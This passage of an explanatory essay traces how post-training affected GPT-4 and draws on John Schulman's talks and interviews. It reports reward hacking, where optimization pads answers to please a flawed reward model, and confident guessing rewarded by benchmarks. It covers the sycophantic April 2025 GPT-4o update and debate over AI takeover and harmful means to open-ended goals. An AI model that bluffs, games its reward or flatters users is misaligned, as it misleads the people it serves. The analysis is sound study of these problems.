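Reinforcement learning lacks this safeguard. A question might have two possible answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer zero, a model that picks the likelier answer with probability $p$ scores $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$ on average. That is highest when $p$ is 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty even though it is right only 70% of the time. GPT-4's rewards were more complicated because they came from human preferences and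 written rules, but they would not necessarily have favored probabilities that matched its accuracy either.

An experiment in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation. Researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with further training on preferences. The supervised version, trained with the same kind of penalty as in pre-training, remained fairly well calibrated. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated. Its training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4 was trained with PPO, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about why GPT-4 became less calibrated.

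Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for confident errors on how the field grades its models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so developers who pursue high scores end up rewarding bluffing. They proposed stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine and "I don't know" would score zero. Answering would then raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% sure.

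They also showed that good calibration after pre-training leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid those errors by saying "I don't know", but it then departs from the probabilities it learned in pre-training, so some loss of calibration in this technical sense may be worthwhile. This does little to justify GPT-4's result, because the MMLU test offered only four answers and no way to abstain.

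Later models have shown the same problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested open models on 22,267 factual queries before and after post-training. The base models made high-confidence errors on at most 0.5% of the queries, and post-training made such errors more common. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

The chat format may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces the problem to how models assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, and argues that developers should routinely measure calibration alongside accuracy.

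The loss of calibration seems to be at least partly reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), another round of supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending a post-trained model with its own base model, which requires no further training. Some blends recovered part of the lost calibration and were also more accurate than the post-trained model alone.

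## How Schulman later described the work

Schulman has spoken publicly about this period several times, but rarely about GPT-4. He has mostly discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI first built on the weaker GPT-3.5, or post-training in general. He gave the most detail about GPT-4 in his 2024 interview with Patel.

### Why imitation can teach guessing

In April 2023, about a month after GPT-4 came out, Schulman gave a lecture at UC Berkeley on post-training and truthfulness. He argued that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up, because trainers write example answers from their own knowledge and can't see what the model learned in pre-training. Suppose an example answer names a small town's first mayor. If the model learned nothing about the town in pre-training, the example mainly teaches it to answer such questions with a confident name, so it supplies one when asked about another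 town. Trainers can also cause the opposite mistake by writing "I don't know" when the model did learn the answer, which teaches it to hold back.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model produces the answers and the reward depends on whether they are right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 use the same idea. Nobody has to know in advance which facts the model has learned, provided the model has some internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. Schulman thought it did, because pre-training rewards accurate probabilities.

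Schulman's argument depends on a grader who recognizes and penalizes wrong answers. GPT-4's rewards came largely from human preferences, and a labeler may not notice an invented detail, such as a mayor's name. Schulman called truthfulness in long answers an open problem and warned that a model that declines too often is unhelpful. GPT-4's results support him only in part, because its accuracy on popular falsehoods rose after RLHF but its probabilities became less reliable. His proposal concerns what the model writes, so a model could still learn to write "I'm not sure" at the right moments even as those probabilities become less reliable.

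Schulman credited earlier work at OpenAI when Manke asked him that month how he got the idea to use RLHF for ChatGPT. He pointed to a paper from the company's safety team, led by Paul Christiano, which applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. The team then used it to train language models to summarize text. Schulman joined in around the time GPT-3 finished training, when he "decided to jump on the bandwagon". GPT-4's credits do not list him under foundational RLHF work, which fits this account.

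### A chain of approximations

His next talk, an invited one at the machine learning conference ICML, was also about the method in general. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations. When researchers can't measure what they want, they build a substitute that is accurate within some range and optimize that. Each substitution can widen the gap between what they wanted and what they get.

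In a process like GPT-4's, the gap can widen when the developer writes the labelers' instructions, when the labelers apply them, when the reward model learns from the labelers' choices, and when PPO searches for answers that score well.

Optimization causes trouble when it goes beyond the range in which the reward model works. For example, if labelers compare answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer ones really are more complete, the reward model learns to favor length. PPO might then push the assistant toward 900-word answers, which no labeler has compared and which are mostly padding, so the score would keep rising as the answers got worse.

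In 2022, Schulman had described the usual remedy to Robin Chauhan, host of the TalkRL podcast. After some reinforcement learning, the assistant has exploited some of the reward model's flaws, so the researchers collect comparisons of its new answers, refit the reward model and train again. Random disagreement among labelers worried him less than the biases they share. A large, noisy dataset can be as good as a small, clean one, because random errors tend to cancel out. But if most labelers slightly prefer long answers, more data only strengthens that bias in the reward model.

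He also told Chauhan that the method extracts little information from people. For WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that searched the web and cited its sources, a labeler might spend half an hour comparing two answers, but the training used only the final verdict. The researchers had also collected separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but using them barely helped. Schulman found this frustrating and thought a better method should exist.

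### How chat data came in

Schulman also begins his history of ChatGPT with WebGPT. He told Patel in the interview published on May 15, 2024, that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the next version had to be conversational. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. It could browse the web, but the team played this feature down because the model already knew so much.

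Schulman said GPT-4 finished training that August. He must have meant pre-training, since he went on to describe the first fine-tuned versions. The date fits the system card, in which OpenAI wrote that it had been iterating on GPT-4 and its deployment plan since early August. It also fits his statement to Manke a year earlier that GPT-4 was done training before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

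OpenAI's reinforcement learning work at the time focused mainly on instruction-following models, because customers were already using them. The first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 therefore used the same methods and data. Schulman said everyone got excited about these versions. They sometimes gave "amazing outputs", but they also hallucinated a lot and could be "pretty unhinged", so they clearly weren't ready for release.

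Schulman said that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives had been testing the GPT-3.5 chatbot, and they liked it without raving about it. He and his colleagues developed it further and eventually combined the instruction and chat data to get the best of both. He didn't specify which model first used the combined data. He presented this as what happened after the unreliable GPT-4 versions, so he probably meant GPT-4, but ChatGPT was in development during the same months. He said "we" throughout, so it is unclear who decided to combine the datasets.

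Schulman thought chat worked better partly because it was a clearer task. The older models had to continue a text "in a nice or helpful way", which confused labelers as well as the models. Given the opening of a complaint to a landlord, for example, it was unclear whether the model should finish the letter, answer it or suggest improvements. In a chat, the user can ask for one of these, and labelers already have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. The resulting model had a more coherent personality and a better grasp of its own limits.

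### Thirty examples and a lot of know-how

Early ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber, neither of which it could do. The team fixed this with surprisingly little data by adding examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. Schulman recalled "something like 30 examples", though he wasn't sure of the number, and they worked even when mixed in with all the other training data. The model also stopped claiming many abilities that the examples didn't cover.

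This is consistent with his argument about imitation. A trainer can't tell whether a model knows who a town's first mayor was, but does know that the model can't send email, and so can write an example answer that is right for the model. Schulman gave similar examples of models generalizing from narrow training. Models fine-tuned only in English usually also behave well in Spanish, and models fine-tuned only on text behave reasonably with images.

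Even so, he doubted that outsiders could easily have made ChatGPT with a public fine-tuning service. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model can't match them perfectly. Without reinforcement learning, people would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds.

Schulman described post-training as "a very complex operation" that requires many skilled people and a lot of tacit knowledge, which a team learns by doing and doesn't fully write down. These requirements gave the leading companies some protection from competitors, though smaller ones could largely catch up by training on a stronger model's outputs. If he is right, a complete description of GPT-4's algorithms would still have left out much of what made them work.

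The job of post-training has also grown. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), who runs Trillium Labs, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to GPT-4's release. He now counts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as part of post-training. These rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a math answer is correct. He says complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because it needs so many resources.

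Some of the know-how concerns side effects. When Patel complained that chatbots were too wordy, Schulman offered several possible causes. One was that labelers may be biased toward long answers. He had told Chauhan the same thing two years earlier, adding that labelers could be instructed to reward brevity. Another was that OpenAI tended to train on one message at a time. Seen alone, a short reply or a clarifying question looks less complete than an answer that covers every possibility, even if it would lead to a better conversation. Text speed may also matter, since people who have to wait for each word want the model to get to the point. Finally, some users like bullet points and "big info dumps".

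### What a hundred Elo points mean

Patel also observed that the current GPT-4 scored about a hundred Elo points higher than the original release, and asked whether post-training was responsible. "Most of that is post-training," Schulman replied. He listed better data, more data, different kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new data.

Elo ratings come from chess. Patel was presumably referring to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher, its expected share of wins is:

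$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Leaving ties aside, two models with equal ratings would each win 50% of their comparisons. With a lead of 100 points, the newer GPT-4 would win about 64% of its comparisons with the original.

The same formula can convert OpenAI's launch results to this scale. Labelers had preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts, which corresponds to about 149 points, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo on 61.1%, or about 78 points. The comparison is rough because the judges and prompts were different, but people seem to have valued a year of further work on GPT-4 about as much as its original improvement over GPT-3.5.

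The Elo gain is compatible with the nearly flat exam scores before and after RLHF. An exam answer is a single letter, while voters see a whole answer. Two models that both know why a piece of code fails would get the same exam score but very different votes if one explained the fix clearly and the other buried it in caveats. The Elo gain also came after the March 2023 model, where the exam comparison stopped. Schulman told Patel that pre-training and post-training improve somewhat different measures.

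His claim of "most" is harder to check. Patel probably meant GPT-4 Turbo, since GPT-4o came out on May 13 and they recorded the interview before May 8, when OpenAI published its *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave. GPT-4 Turbo had more recent knowledge than the original, so OpenAI must have trained it on newer text as well. Schulman was in a good position to judge how much each kind of training contributed, but he gave no measurements.

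### "That does feel very safe"

The most disputed part of the interview concerns safety. Schulman told Patel that training models with RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to produce a message that pleases a person and has no concern for anything else in the world. He was talking about RLHF in general, but he had made nearly the same argument to Manke about the GPT models in 2023. He said then that they had no long-term goals and therefore no reason to want to change the outside world. He thought an AI takeover "quite unlikely" and some of the arguments that it was likely "a little far-fetched". He was more immediately concerned about misuse by people, and said GPT-4 could have caused many problems if OpenAI had released it without safeguards.

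In 2024 he limited the claim, saying that a model that has to carry out a long series of actions with tools might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" to reach its result. He found it hard to imagine a model trying to take over the world to write a small web app, but said an open-ended assignment such as "make money" might lead to harmful behavior as a means to that end.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, was impressed by Schulman's willingness to admit what he didn't know, but found this answer worrisome. He thought Schulman was too quick to dismiss the possibility that an AI with a limited task would act outside its intended scope, though he gave him credit for seeing the problem with "make money". He also expected the methods Schulman relied on to stop working on a system that could outsmart its overseers. Mowshowitz was arguing about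 future systems, so his objection mostly doesn't apply to Schulman's claim about the chatbots of 2024.

A more direct test came in April 2025, eight months after Schulman left OpenAI, when the company updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

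This episode undermines the reassurance Schulman drew from approval-seeking, but it doesn't refute his argument about takeover, since nothing in it suggests a model with plans of its own. The model was producing text that people liked, as he had described, and the danger was in what the text might lead them to do. A thumbs-up is also another substitute of the kind he had warned about at ICML, because it records that a user enjoyed an answer, which doesn't mean the answer was good for them.

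### Looking back from outside OpenAI

When Schulman left in August 2024, he wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. The word "return" suggests that he had been doing more managing than research by then, but it doesn't show how he divided his time in 2022. In January 2025, he and Zoph gave a Stanford seminar on ChatGPT's development from its first prototypes to a large product. Stanford HAI listed factual accuracy, the subject of his Berkeley lecture almost two years earlier, among the open problems they would discuss.

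According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, Schulman thinks a few people with full hindsight could have built a GPT-3.5-level model in 2018 or 2019. Hindsight would have supplied the knowledge that large, skilled teams spent years acquiring, so this view need not conflict with his emphasis on such teams. Schulman himself lacked that knowledge at the time. He told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him in 2019 and that he redirected his team to language models only after GPT-3.

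He explained some of that early doubt in the discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026. In the Chinese transcript that Zhang Yaqi published in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement), Schulman recalls a feeling in OpenAI's early days that next-token prediction would not produce intelligence, though it turned out to work. People thought that the interesting parts of a text accounted for so little of the training loss that noise would drown them out, and that researchers would therefore have to design better objectives.

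Schulman's explanation of why chatbots sound alike has changed. In 2024 he mentioned users' tastes, choices in training, and labelers who might be pasting in answers from their favorite chatbot. In 2026, according to Zhang's transcript, he said that reinforcement learning itself reduces variety, so models reuse the same story themes and character names. He also worried that many open models are trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude and end up writing like it. In 2024 he had discussed such copying mainly as a way for smaller companies to catch up.

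His views on the human part of the work have changed less. In 2024 he guessed that a fairly long document could capture most of what a big set of preference data teaches a model, but somebody would still have to decide what the document should contain. In 2026 he described specifying the right goal as the first part of alignment, and said that post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. His current employer, Thinking Machines, wants more people to make those decisions. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), an unsigned company statement, objects that a handful of places train most AI and then freeze it, and proposes tools that let people adapt models themselves.
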